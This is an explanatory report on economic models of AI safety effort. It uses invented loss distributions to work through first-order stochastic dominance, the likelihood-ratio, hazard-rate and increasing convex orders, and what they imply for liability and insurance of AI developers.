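# Modelling AI developers' safety effort as a change in the distribution of losses

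## Safety effort, losses and their distribution

In economic models of AI safety, a developer decides how much to spend on making its systems less harmful, and the spending changes the odds of harms of different sizes. A common assumption, known as first-order stochastic dominance, is that extra effort lowers the chance of a loss above any given size. This is probably true of many ordinary precautions, but for AI it is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it covers both minor faults and catastrophes. Results about liability, insurance and competition between developers depend on it.

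Safety effort, written *a*, is whatever a developer gives up to reduce harm, whether money, computing power, staff time or time lost to delay. As an example of delay, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently put off training its next model. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) warned against taking the word "effort" literally, since the same model fits a lawyer serving a client or a doctor treating a patient. Treating *a* as a single number is a simplification, because a month of delay and a month of extra testing may affect the losses quite differently.

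The loss, *L*, is the harm that an AI system causes over a stated period, on a scale where larger is worse. The probability of harm depends on the period. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of harm from any one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher, because it builds up across users and over time. Two very different probabilities can therefore both be correct for the same system if one is per interaction and the other is per year.

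### Loss distributions and exceedance probabilities

A loss distribution gives the probability of each possible loss. Distribution A describes an invented developer that makes little safety effort. Over the period, its system causes no loss with probability 0.90, a loss of $1 billion with probability 0.07, $10 billion with probability 0.025, and $1,000 billion with probability 0.005.

The cumulative distribution, F(x), is the probability that the loss is at most x. For A it is 0.90 at zero, 0.97 at $1 billion, 0.995 at $10 billion and 1 at $1,000 billion. Subtracting F(x) from 1 gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the loss is greater than x. For A this is 0.10 at zero, 0.03 at $1 billion, 0.005 at $10 billion, and 0 at $1,000 billion and above.

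Insurers use exceedance probabilities for hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorism. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, separates two versions of the curve, one for the largest single loss in a year and one for the year's total. *L* is a total. Legislators often think in terms of single incidents instead. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If each loss in A comes from one incident and consists of property damage, the chance of passing the dollar threshold is 0.03, which excludes a loss of exactly $1 billion. Some risk analysts draw the curve for losses of "at least x", which would give 0.10 at the same point.

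The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For A:

0.07 × 1 + 0.025 × 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.32 billion dollars.

The area under the exceedance curve gives the same figure. The curve is at 0.10 over the first billion, 0.03 over the next nine billion and 0.005 over the remaining 990 billion, so the area is 0.10 + 0.27 + 4.95 = 5.32 billion.

About 94 percent of the $5.32 billion expected loss comes from the one outcome with a probability of 1 in 200. A system that reliably caused $5.32 billion of damage in every period would have the same expected loss, but almost nobody would regard the two as the same problem. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, explains that a single expected value does not show whether the risk lies in many small losses or a few enormous ones.

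In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. They wanted an analyst to list what can happen, how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do, and then to plot the cumulative probabilities. They wrote that it is "the curve itself which is the risk", and thought a single curve was not enough if the analyst was unsure of the probabilities. The distinction now matters for the EU's AI Act, which defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues argue that if regulators read this as a product, an extreme but improbable harm could end up in the minimal-risk class.

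### The single probability of disaster

People often discuss AI risk using one number, the probability *p* of a disaster. This assumes a loss distribution with two outcomes, a loss of fixed size X with probability *p* and no loss otherwise. The exceedance probability is *p* at every level from zero up to X and zero above that, and the expected loss is *p* times X. In this model, safety effort can help only by lowering *p*, and everyone who prefers no loss to a loss of X will agree that a lower *p* is better, however bad they think that loss would be.

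This simplicity depends on someone having decided what counts as a disaster. In A, *p* is 0.10 if any loss counts, 0.03 if the loss must exceed $1 billion, and 0.005 if only the $1,000 billion loss counts. With two outcomes, these three probabilities would be the same, but with four, effort can lower one while raising another, so it is no longer obvious what "safer" means.

### From effort and chance to F(x|a)

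The most natural way to model an accident is to let the loss L(a, θ) depend on effort, a, and on luck, θ, which stands for everything the developer does not control. For example, θ could be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. At low effort, the loss is $1,000 billion if θ is below 0.005, $10 billion if it is between 0.005 and 0.03, $1 billion if it is between 0.03 and 0.10, and zero above that. This rule produces distribution A. More effort moves the cut points, which produces another distribution.

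Once the modeller has worked out a distribution of losses for each level of effort, θ can be dropped. This leaves a family of distributions, F(x|a), which gives the probability that the loss is at most *x* when effort is *a*. The developer chooses one distribution from this family by choosing *a*, and more effort costs more.

This step comes from the economics of hidden action, which studies contracts where one side cannot observe what the other does. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, started with a payoff that depends on action and chance. He then followed James Mirrlees's papers of 1974 and 1976, which left out the chance variable and worked directly with the payoff's distribution. This approach was attractive partly because the calculus that economists had used on the older version could break down. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the older version the "state-space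 representation" and Mirrlees's the "parameterized distribution characterization".

The dominance assumption came with the new form. Holmström observed that if more effort never lowers the payoff for any given θ, it shifts the distribution towards higher payoffs in the sense of first-order dominance. By the same logic, more effort shifts a distribution of losses towards lower losses. Holmström's example was driving, where more care presumably makes both small and large accidents less probable. Later authors have applied the assumption to AI with little comment. Ge and Zhu (2023), for example, called it "a natural assumption" in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*.

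Dropping θ discards information about which circumstances lead to accidents. Suppose that extra effort halves the probability of every loss in A. Half of the old accidents may no longer happen, or the safety work may prevent all of them but cause new ones, half as often, in circumstances that used to be harmless. F(x|a) is identical in the two cases. The difference would matter to an engineer and to the new victims, but a modeller who looks only at total losses cannot see it. The assumption of dominance is therefore weaker than a claim that safety work never backfires, because safety work may backfire in some circumstances and still improve the distribution as a whole.

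### Why an assumption about the whole distribution

A modeller could make a much weaker assumption, for instance only that effort lowers the expected loss. That would be enough if everyone counted losses in the same way and the developer paid for all of them.

People disagree about how bad each loss is. Losses are usually measured in money, which works well enough for property damage but, as Gasiola and colleagues note, poorly for harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission gave up on putting a monetary value on harm to fundamental rights. Courts sometimes have to set one, as when an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. The most extreme losses are even harder to value, and there is no agreed dollar figure for human extinction. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could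 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Suppose one person takes the dollar figures in A at face value, while another thinks a loss of $1,000 billion should count ten times over because of the disorder it would bring. The first puts the expected loss at 5.32 and the second at 50.32. They will disagree about how much a given safety measure is worth, and sometimes about whether it is worth having at all, but they still agree about which losses are worse than which. Exceedance probabilities depend only on that ranking. If the second person relabels the largest loss as 10,000, the chance of something worse than the $10 billion loss is still 0.005. People who weigh losses differently can therefore agree on a comparison of exceedance probabilities even when they disagree on a comparison of averages.

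The other difficulty is that whoever pays for a loss seldom pays all of it. Suppose the developer in A has assets of $10 billion and no insurance, and owes compensation for every loss. It pays $1 billion for the smallest loss and $10 billion, all it has, for each of the other two. Its expected payment is 0.07 + 0.25 + 0.05, or $0.37 billion, about 7 percent of the expected loss. The $1,000 billion outcome accounts for most of the expected loss but less than a seventh of the expected payment.

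Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. The company's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the filing mentions limits to insurers' expertise.

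The public, the developer and the insurer therefore each bear a different function of the same loss. This developer's financial reason to take care comes from the $0.37 billion, and knowing that effort lowers the expected loss is not enough to determine how effort affects that amount. To draw conclusions about all three parties, a modeller has to specify how effort changes the whole distribution of losses.

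### Five invented distributions

There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate such a curve for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites loss of control over an AI system as a risk for which no relevant historical data exist. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues add that analysts have not yet imagined some of the events to which they would need to assign probabilities. They propose constructing the distribution by having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, an official data request asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, an event that has never happened.

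The numbers below are invented and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Distribution A is the low-effort case already described, and distributions B to E show four ways extra safety work might change it.

| Invented distribution | No loss | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 5.32 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 2.66 |
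| C | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0155 | 0.0045 | 4.685 |
| D | 0.96 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 7.105 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 2.28 |

In B, the safety work halves the probability of every loss. Accidents become rarer but have the same mix of sizes as before, with one in twenty reaching $1,000 billion. A team might get a result like this if it found and fixed half of a system's flaws without regard to how dangerous each one was.

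C has as few accidents as B, but the effort has mostly prevented small ones. The chance of the largest loss falls only from 0.005 to 0.0045. The accidents that do happen are more likely to be very bad, with 9 percent reaching $1,000 billion, compared with 5 percent in A. Testing that catches everyday faults but seldom catches rare ones could produce a distribution like C.

D reduces the frequency of accidents the most, to 0.04, but the chance of the $1,000 billion loss rises from 0.005 to 0.007. This could happen if users came to trust a system that rarely fails and gave it work they would once have done themselves. The expected loss rises by about a third, although accidents are less than half as frequent.

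In E, the frequency of accidents rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and all of the increase is in $1 billion losses. The two larger losses become rarer, with the frequency of the largest falling from 0.005 to 0.002. A developer might produce this pattern by shutting its system down at the first sign of trouble, which would cause more interruptions that cost its customers money but let fewer failures become enormous.

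## First-order stochastic dominance and what follows from it

Distributions B to E all come from extra safety work on A, but only B and C improve on A at every size of loss, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. One loss distribution dominates another if its exceedance probability is no higher at any level *x* and is lower at one or more levels. If more effort always has this effect, F(x|a) never falls at any *x* as *a* rises. If F also changes smoothly with effort, its derivative with respect to *a* is at least zero everywhere.

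Many textbooks use the opposite sign because they deal with gains. A better distribution of gains makes low outcomes less likely, so more effort lowers F. *Underestimation of probability modifications* (Etner and Jeleva, 2012), a paper on why people may spend little on prevention, follows this convention. Probability theorists describe variables as larger or smaller rather than better. In *Stochastic Orders*, Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007) call the relation the "usual stochastic order", and the variable that is less likely to take large values is the smaller one. They would call B smaller than A, while in this report's terminology B dominates A, because a smaller loss is better.

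*Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, a survey, dates the earliest forms of stochastic dominance to 1932, and the statistician Erich Lehmann worked out its basic properties in 1955. Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) brought it to economists, who wanted to rank gambles without knowing exactly how the person choosing valued each outcome. It became a standard tool after a series of papers in 1969 and 1970, including Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969).

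### Three equivalent statements

A disutility function, d(x), gives how bad a particular person considers a loss of *x*. It is increasing if a larger loss never counts as less bad than a smaller one. The following statements about high and low effort are equivalent:

- At every level *x*, the loss is no more likely to exceed *x* under high effort than under low effort.
- For every increasing disutility function, expected disutility is no higher under high effort, provided the expectations exist.
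- A single random draw can generate both losses in such a way that the loss under high effort is never the larger of the two.

To get from exceedance probabilities to disutility, build up the disutility in steps. With the four possible losses in A to E, everyone starts from d(0). A loss above zero adds at least the step from d(0) to d(1), a loss above $1 billion adds the step from d(1) to d(10), and a loss above $10 billion adds the last step. On average, then,

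expected disutility = d(0) + [d(1) − d(0)] × P(L > 0) + [d(10) − d(1)] × P(L > 1) + [d(1,000) − d(10)] × P(L > 10).

Effort changes only the probabilities in this formula. None of the brackets is negative, so if no exceedance probability rises, the total cannot rise. When d(x) is *x*, the formula gives the area under the exceedance curve, which for A was $5.32 billion. For losses that can take any value, Shaked and Shanthikumar approximate d with more and more small steps and take the limit. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a set of lecture notes, has a similar proof.

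Conversely, suppose high effort is at least as good for every increasing d. This includes, for each *x*, the d that is 0 up to *x* and 1 above it, which describes someone who does not care about losses up to *x* and considers all losses above *x* equally bad. Expected disutility under this d is the exceedance probability at *x*, so high effort cannot raise the exceedance probability at any *x*. Few people have such preferences, but a regulator who only counts incidents above a legal threshold comes close.

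Pairing two losses through a common random draw is an example of a coupling in probability theory. Here the draw is θ, the random number between 0 and 1 from the accident model described earlier. A's cut points were 0.005 for the largest loss, 0.03 for the next and 0.10 for the smallest, and these are also its exceedance probabilities. Under B they are 0.0025, 0.015 and 0.05. A draw of 0.004 gives a loss of $1,000 billion under A and $10 billion under B, and a draw of 0.02 gives $10 billion under A and $1 billion under B. No draw gives a larger loss under B than under A.

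The same construction works for any pair of distributions. The loss exceeds *x* when θ is below the exceedance probability at *x*. If that probability is lower under high effort, every draw that produces a loss above *x* under high effort also does so under low effort. If no draw gives a larger loss under high effort, none gives a larger disutility, so average disutility cannot be larger. The three statements are therefore equivalent.

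The coupling is a mathematical device that pairs old accidents with new ones by size, regardless of cause. Real accidents need not correspond in this way.

The second statement is about people who average their disutility, but *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* lists several other theories of choice under which people still prefer the dominating gamble. One is cumulative prospect theory, in which people give some probabilities too much or too little weight.

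### Applying the test to A to E

Since the invented losses take only four values, three comparisons are enough. No distribution ever exceeds $1,000 billion.

| Invented distribution | Chance of a loss above zero | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.005 | |
| B | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | Dominates A |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0045 | Dominates A |
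| D | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.007 | Crosses A |
| E | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | Crosses A |

B and C have lower figures than A in every column. D is better than A at the two lower thresholds but worse at $10 billion, so someone who mainly wants fewer accidents will prefer D, and someone who mainly fears the largest loss will prefer A. If the choice is between A and E, the first person will prefer A and the second will prefer E. They disagree in both cases even though neither is mistaken about the probabilities.

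Shaked and Shanthikumar give a shortcut that uses the probabilities of the individual outcomes. For each outcome, from the smallest loss to the largest, one subtracts the high-effort probability from the low-effort probability. If the sign of the difference changes exactly once, from minus to plus, high effort dominates. For C, the differences are −0.05, +0.04, +0.0095 and +0.0005, so it passes. D fails because its last difference is −0.002, so the sign changes a second time. A distribution can fail the shortcut and still dominate, so after a failure one has to check the exceedance probabilities.

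B dominates C as well as A, though B and C have the same chance of having any loss at all. Seven of the ten possible pairs among the five distributions cross, so dominance doesn't rank them. A modeller who assumes dominance therefore rules out many pairs, since two distributions chosen without that assumption in mind will often cross.

### What dominance guarantees

A distribution that dominates another has a lower expected loss, because d(x) = *x* is one of the disutility functions under which everyone agrees it is better. Shaked and Shanthikumar also prove that if one distribution is at least as good as another at every level and the two have the same finite mean, they are identical. A safety measure that changes the distribution but not the expected loss must therefore raise the exceedance probability at some level. A lower mean does not guarantee dominance. E's expected loss is less than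 half of A's, but E does not dominate A. Shaked and Shanthikumar cite a proof by Brockett and Kahane that no finite number of comparisons between averages, such as the average loss and the average squared loss, is enough to establish dominance.

No quantile rises either. The 98 percent quantile, for example, is the smallest level that the loss stays within with a probability of at least 98 percent. It is $10 billion for A and $1 billion for B, while the 99 percent quantile is $10 billion for both. Banks and insurers call such a quantile value at risk. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, note that the converse also holds, so checking every quantile is equivalent to checking every exceedance probability.

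Dominance also carries over to any payment that never decreases as the loss grows. If a developer pays for losses only up to $10 billion, its expected payment is $0.37 billion under A, $0.185 billion under B and $0.23 billion under C. An insurer that covers the part of a loss between a deductible and a limit also expects to pay no more when effort is higher. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number, for example to adjust for inflation, does not change the ranking.

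#### Uncertain scenarios

Suppose nobody knows whether people will use an AI system lightly or heavily, but high effort gives the better distribution of losses in both cases. If effort does not affect the chance of heavy use, high effort also gives the better distribution overall, because the overall probability of exceeding any given loss is a weighted average of the probabilities under light and heavy use, with the same weights for both levels of effort.

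This no longer works if effort changes the weights. Suppose heavy use leads to A under low effort and to B under high effort, while light use never causes a loss. If heavy use has a probability of 0.3 under low effort, the chance of a loss is 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03. If the extra safety attracts users and raises the probability of heavy use to 0.9, the chance of a loss becomes 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The other two exceedance probabilities also rise by half. High effort is therefore worse overall, even though it is better under heavy use and makes no difference under light use.

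#### Other risks

A developer or a government faces many risks besides the one that a given safety measure reduces. If these other losses are independent of the AI losses, including them in the total preserves dominance. Under the coupling, the AI loss in every draw is no larger with high effort than with low effort, and adding the same other loss to both doesn't change that. By the same reasoning, if ten developers with independent losses all move from A to B, the industry's total loss improves in the sense of dominance.

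The theorem requires the losses to be independent. If safety work moved the remaining accidents into periods when other systems were also failing, large total losses could become more likely even though the AI losses on their own had improved. Developers whose systems share a flaw do not have independent losses, so the theorem does not apply to their total.

Shaked and Shanthikumar prove a related result for totals made up of a random number of accidents. If the number of accidents and the size of each one both become stochastically smaller, so does the total, provided the sizes are independent of each other and of the number. Dominance can also hold without both decreases, as it does between A and C, whose accidents are rarer than A's but tend to be larger.

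Unrelated risks can even create dominance. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that if one gamble has a higher mean than another, there is an independent risk that, when added to both, makes the first dominate the second. In principle, a large enough background risk could therefore make E dominate A when added to both, although E and A cross. The background risk generally needs thick tails, meaning that extreme values are not too rare. One of the paper's examples pairs a small bet with a background risk whose standard deviation is about $3,500, which is realistic for a household with a house and a job. For a loss of $1,000 billion, the background risk would have to be vast and still unrelated to AI, so the result is probably not a good reason to stop worrying about distributions that cross.

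#### Infinite expected losses

Analysts often model catastrophes with a Pareto distribution, in which the exceedance probability at *x* is (m/x)^α for any *x* above a minimum loss *m*. If α is 1 or less, the area under the exceedance curve grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. Chen and colleagues mention work that models nuclear power accidents in this way.

In an invented case, separate from A to E, α is 1 and safety effort lowers *m* from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The expected loss is infinite with or without the effort, so comparing means is useless. But high effort dominates, because it halves the chance of a loss above every threshold from $1 billion up and doesn't raise the chance at any lower threshold. The chance of a loss above $10 billion, for example, falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

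Counterintuitively, sharing losses can make each party worse off in the sense of first-order dominance. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens when the losses are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution with an infinite mean. If two developers in the low-effort version of this example agreed to split their losses equally, the chance that each would bear more than $10 billion would rise from 10 percent to about 11.5 percent. Each developer would bear only half of its own losses but also half of the other's, and with tails this heavy the second effect is stronger. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, calls this a "diversification penalty".

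Such rankings are of limited use as advice, because dominance brings agreement only among people whose expected disutility is finite. A risk-averse person, who would rather have the average loss for certain than face the gamble, has an expected utility of minus infinity whether or not the developers share. As Chen and colleagues point out, expected utility then gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

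### What dominance leaves open

Dominance gives the direction of the change but not its size. If extra effort lowered the chance of the $1,000 billion loss in A from 0.005 to 0.004999 and left the chances of the smaller losses unchanged, the new distribution would dominate A even though the two would be nearly identical.

Dominance does not imply diminishing returns to effort either. Suppose that one unit of effort turns A into C and a second unit turns C into B. Each step is an improvement in the sense of dominance. The first unit halves the probability of any loss, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the second leaves it unchanged. But the second unit lowers the probability of the $1,000 billion loss by 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for the first. The expected loss falls by $0.635 billion with the first unit and by $2.025 billion with the second. A developer who skipped the second unit because it would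 not make accidents less frequent would therefore miss most of the reduction in expected loss.

Modellers who need diminishing returns have to assume them separately. Fagart and Fluet (2012) discuss a common condition in *The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money*. For losses, it requires the probability of exceeding any given loss to fall at a slowing rate as effort rises. They report that economists generally consider the condition "quite restrictive" and that most commonly used distributions do not satisfy it. The sequence from A to C to B violates it at the $10 billion threshold.

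The accidents that still happen may also be worse, as they are in C. The chance that an accident is a $1,000 billion catastrophe is 0.005/0.10, or 5 percent, under A and 0.0045/0.05, or 9 percent, under C. Catastrophes are slightly rarer under C, but accidents as a whole are much rarer, so catastrophes make up a larger share of them. The average accident costs $53.2 billion under A and $93.7 billion under C.

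Among periods with an accident, A dominates C. The chance that an accident costs more than $1 billion is 30 percent under A and 40 percent under C, and the chance that it costs more than $10 billion is 5 percent under A and 9 percent under C. An investigator who studied only accident reports might reasonably conclude that the extra safety work had made the system more dangerous, and emergency services would be right to prepare for worse accidents under C. But the public is still better off under C, because a catastrophe is less likely over the whole period. A stronger assumption, the hazard-rate order, rules out cases like this.

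### Gross and net losses

The loss *L* is gross, meaning that it includes the harm the system causes but not the cost of preventing it. Whoever pays for safety work bears *L* plus that cost, written c(a), and dominance does not normally hold for the total.

Suppose the developer pays for all the harm it causes, and moving from A to B costs it $0.1 billion. It then pays nothing in 90 percent of periods under A, but at least $0.1 billion in every period under B, including the 95 percent without an accident. The two distributions of total cost cross, because the chance that total cost exceeds $0.05 billion is 0.10 under A and 1 under B, while the chance that it exceeds $5 billion is 0.03 under A and 0.015 under B.

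Making safety work cheaper would not make B dominate A. However small the cost, the developer is certain to lose more than an amount just below it under B, and unlikely to lose more than that amount under A. Effort that costs money could dominate only if low effort were certain to cause a loss at least as large as the money spent, and in A the most likely outcome is no loss.

Etner and Jeleva describe paying for prevention as two opposing changes. It improves the probabilities of the outcomes, but makes every outcome worse by the amount spent. Each change alone is a case of first-order dominance, so everyone agrees that the first is good and the second is bad. People disagree about the combination because they differ in how much they care about the change in probabilities. Etner and Jeleva call people who react too little to such changes "fatalists", and show that they spend less on prevention.

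In the example, the safety work lowers the expected total cost from $5.32 billion to $2.76 billion, so a developer that paid for all the harm and cared only about the average would buy it. A more risk-averse developer would not necessarily pay more for it, because prevention can fail and leave the developer worse off than if it had never paid, with a total cost of $1,000.1 billion in the worst case. *Risk Aversion, Downside Risk Aversion and Paying for Stochastic Improvements* (Chiu, 2012) shows that one person will pay more than another for this kind of protection if they are more averse to risk in general and less averse to downside risk, which is risk concentrated among the worst outcomes.

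Economists include the cost of effort in two main ways. They can subtract it separately, as if effort were unpleasant work with no effect on the developer's wealth, or treat it as money and subtract it from the payoff before working out how much the developer values the result. Fagart and Fluet observe that most of the theory subtracts it separately because this is easier to handle, and that doing so is awkward when a firm makes the effort. Either way, the modeller can assume dominance for the gross loss and let the cost determine how much effort is worth making.

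People who bear the harm but give up nothing for the safety effort can compare A and B by gross loss alone, and for them B is better. A bystander may be in this position when the developer pays for extra testing out of its profits. If the safety measure is a delay, customers lose something by waiting longer for a useful product, so dominance in the gross loss does not determine whether the delay is good for them.

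## Stronger and weaker orderings of loss distributions

First-order dominance ranks C ahead of A even though C's accidents are worse, and it does not rank E against A even though E's expected loss is less than half of A's. C fails two stronger orderings, the likelihood-ratio order and the hazard-rate order, while E passes a weaker one, the increasing convex order. The table gives the figures for testing all three on the invented distributions. Each ratio is a distribution's figure divided by A's.

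| Invented distribution | Ratio of probabilities to A's, at losses of 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 | Ratio of exceedance probabilities to A's, above 0, 1 and 10 | Expected loss above 0, 1 and 10 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | | | 5.32, 5.22, 4.95 |
| B | 1.06, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.66, 2.61, 2.475 |
| C | 1.06, 0.43, 0.62, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.90 | 4.685, 4.635, 4.455 |
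| D | 1.07, 0.36, 0.32, 1.40 | 0.40, 0.50, 1.40 | 7.105, 7.065, 6.93 |
| E | 0.98, 1.43, 0.72, 0.40 | 1.20, 0.67, 0.40 | 2.28, 2.16, 1.98 |

### The likelihood-ratio order

High effort is better than low effort in the likelihood-ratio order if the ratio

p(x | high effort) / p(x | low effort)

never rises as the loss *x* grows. Here p is the probability of a loss of exactly *x*, or the probability density if losses can take any value. Effort must therefore be at least as effective, in proportion, against a larger loss as against a smaller one.

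B passes because its ratio falls from 1.06 to 0.50 and stays there. C fails because its safety work removes 57 percent of the $1 billion losses but only 38 percent of the $10 billion losses and 10 percent of the $1,000 billion losses, so its ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.90.

Economists usually call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. They use it to infer effort from outcomes, because it makes a smaller loss at least as strong evidence of high effort as a larger one. Dümbgen and Mösching (2022) prove in *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* that the order holds exactly when first-order dominance still holds given any partial information about the size of the loss. Suppose an insurer has learned only that a loss was either $1 billion or $10 billion. The chance that it was the larger one is 26 percent under A and B, but 34 percent under C. Given this information, C is worse than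 A, even though it is better overall.

### The hazard-rate order

The hazard-rate order asks for less, because it considers only one kind of partial information, that the loss has passed some threshold. It requires the ratio

P(L > x | high effort) / P(L > x | low effort)

never to rise as *x* grows. For C the ratio is 0.5 above zero, 0.67 above $1 billion and 0.9 above $10 billion, so C fails again.

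C's remaining accidents are worse because its exceedance ratio rises between zero and $10 billion. The chance that a loss above *x* is also above a higher level *y* is P(L > y) divided by P(L > x). Dividing this chance under high effort by the same chance under low effort gives the exceedance ratio at *y* divided by the exceedance ratio at *x*. So if the exceedance ratio is higher at *y* than at *x*, a loss above *x* is more likely to exceed *y* under high effort than under low effort. For C, with *x* at zero and *y* at $10 billion, the two ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, so the share of accidents that become catastrophes rises by a factor of 1.8, from 5 to 9 percent.

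E fails the order because its ratio rises before it falls. The order also covers a threshold just below zero, which every outcome exceeds, so the ratio starts at 1. It then rises to 1.20 because E has more accidents than A. The ratio does fall across the three thresholds in the table, and E's accidents are milder than A's.

The name comes from reliability engineering, where the hazard rate is the chance that a device of a given age fails now. For losses, size replaces age, so the hazard rate is the chance that a loss that has reached a given size grows no larger. Under A, 70 percent of accidents stop at $1 billion, and under C only 60 percent do. A high hazard rate is therefore desirable for losses.

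The hazard-rate order compares hazard rates across loss sizes, whereas the hazard in models of catastrophe is a rate over time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, hazard accumulates while AI capabilities advance, and the baseline probability of catastrophe without any slowdown is 75 percent. When the only outcomes are catastrophe and no loss, the choice of order makes no difference. Anything that lowers the probability of catastrophe makes the ratio of new to old probability greater than 1 for no loss and less than 1 for catastrophe, which satisfies the likelihood-ratio order and every weaker one.

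### The increasing convex order

The safeguard in E, which often halts the service, causes more small losses in exchange for fewer catastrophes. First-order dominance forbids any such exchange, however favourable. The increasing convex order allows it if, for every threshold *t*, the average of

max(L − t, 0)

is no higher under high effort. This average is the expected loss above *t*. At a threshold of $10 billion, a loss of $1,000 billion counts as $990 billion and smaller losses count as nothing, which gives 0.005 × 990, or $4.95 billion, under A and $1.98 billion under E. E also has the lower figure at zero and at $1 billion. Between one possible loss and the next, the figure changes in a straight line, so there is no need to check other thresholds.

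Actuaries call this the stop-loss order. Guéant (2026) explains in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* that the expected loss above *t* is the pure premium, before costs and profit, for a contract that covers everything above *t*. An equivalent test compares expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, at every probability level. Losses in the worst 1 percent of periods average $505 billion under A and $208 billion under E.

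People agree on this order if their disutility is increasing and convex, meaning that each further billion is at least as bad for them as the one before. To see why, let s₁ be the disutility per billion between zero and $1 billion, s₂ between $1 billion and $10 billion, and s₃ between $10 billion and $1,000 billion. Then

expected disutility = d(0) + s₁ × (expected loss) + (s₂ − s₁) × (expected loss above 1) + (s₃ − s₂) × (expected loss above 10).

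When disutility is convex, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃, so none of the multipliers is negative. Therefore, if effort lowers all three expected losses, it cannot raise expected disutility.

Distributions that cross only once can be compared with a shortcut that *Variance Contracts* (2020) attributes to Karlin and Novikoff (1963). If one distribution has a mean no higher than the other's, and its exceedance probability is higher for small losses and lower for large ones, it is better in the increasing convex order. E passes this test against A, and A passes it against D. The order ranks all five distributions, with E best, followed by B, C, A and D. Anyone who is averse to risk and bears the whole loss will therefore rank D last, even though it has the fewest accidents.

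The agreement does not extend to people who pay only part of the loss. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and is liable for the full loss. It pays $1 billion in any accident, so it expects to pay $0.12 billion under E and $0.10 billion under A. Any developer with assets below $3 billion expects to pay more under E, which first-order dominance would have ruled out.

### The chain of implications

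Each order implies the next:

likelihood-ratio order → hazard-rate order → first-order dominance → increasing convex order → expected loss no higher.

**From likelihood ratio to hazard rate.** The exceedance ratio at any threshold is an average of the probability ratios for all larger losses, weighted by those losses' probabilities under low effort. For C, the exceedance ratio at a threshold of zero is 0.5, which is an average of 0.43, 0.62 and 0.90 with most of the weight on 0.43. Raising the threshold past an outcome drops that outcome's ratio from the average. Under the likelihood-ratio order, the dropped ratio is at least as high as those that remain, so the average cannot rise.

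The hazard-rate order does not imply the likelihood-ratio order, as B and C show. B's exceedance probabilities divided by C's are 1, 0.75 and 0.56, so B is better in the hazard-rate order. But the ratios of the individual probabilities are 1, 1.17, 0.81 and 0.56, and the initial rise means that B is not better in the likelihood-ratio order. A $1 billion loss is more likely under B than under C, and in periods that cost at most $1 billion, the chance of a loss is 3.6 percent under B and 3.1 percent under C. An analyst whose records left out every larger loss would conclude that B was the riskier system. *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) includes the reversed hazard rate order, which, unlike the hazard-rate order, covers losses known to be below a threshold. The likelihood-ratio order implies both.

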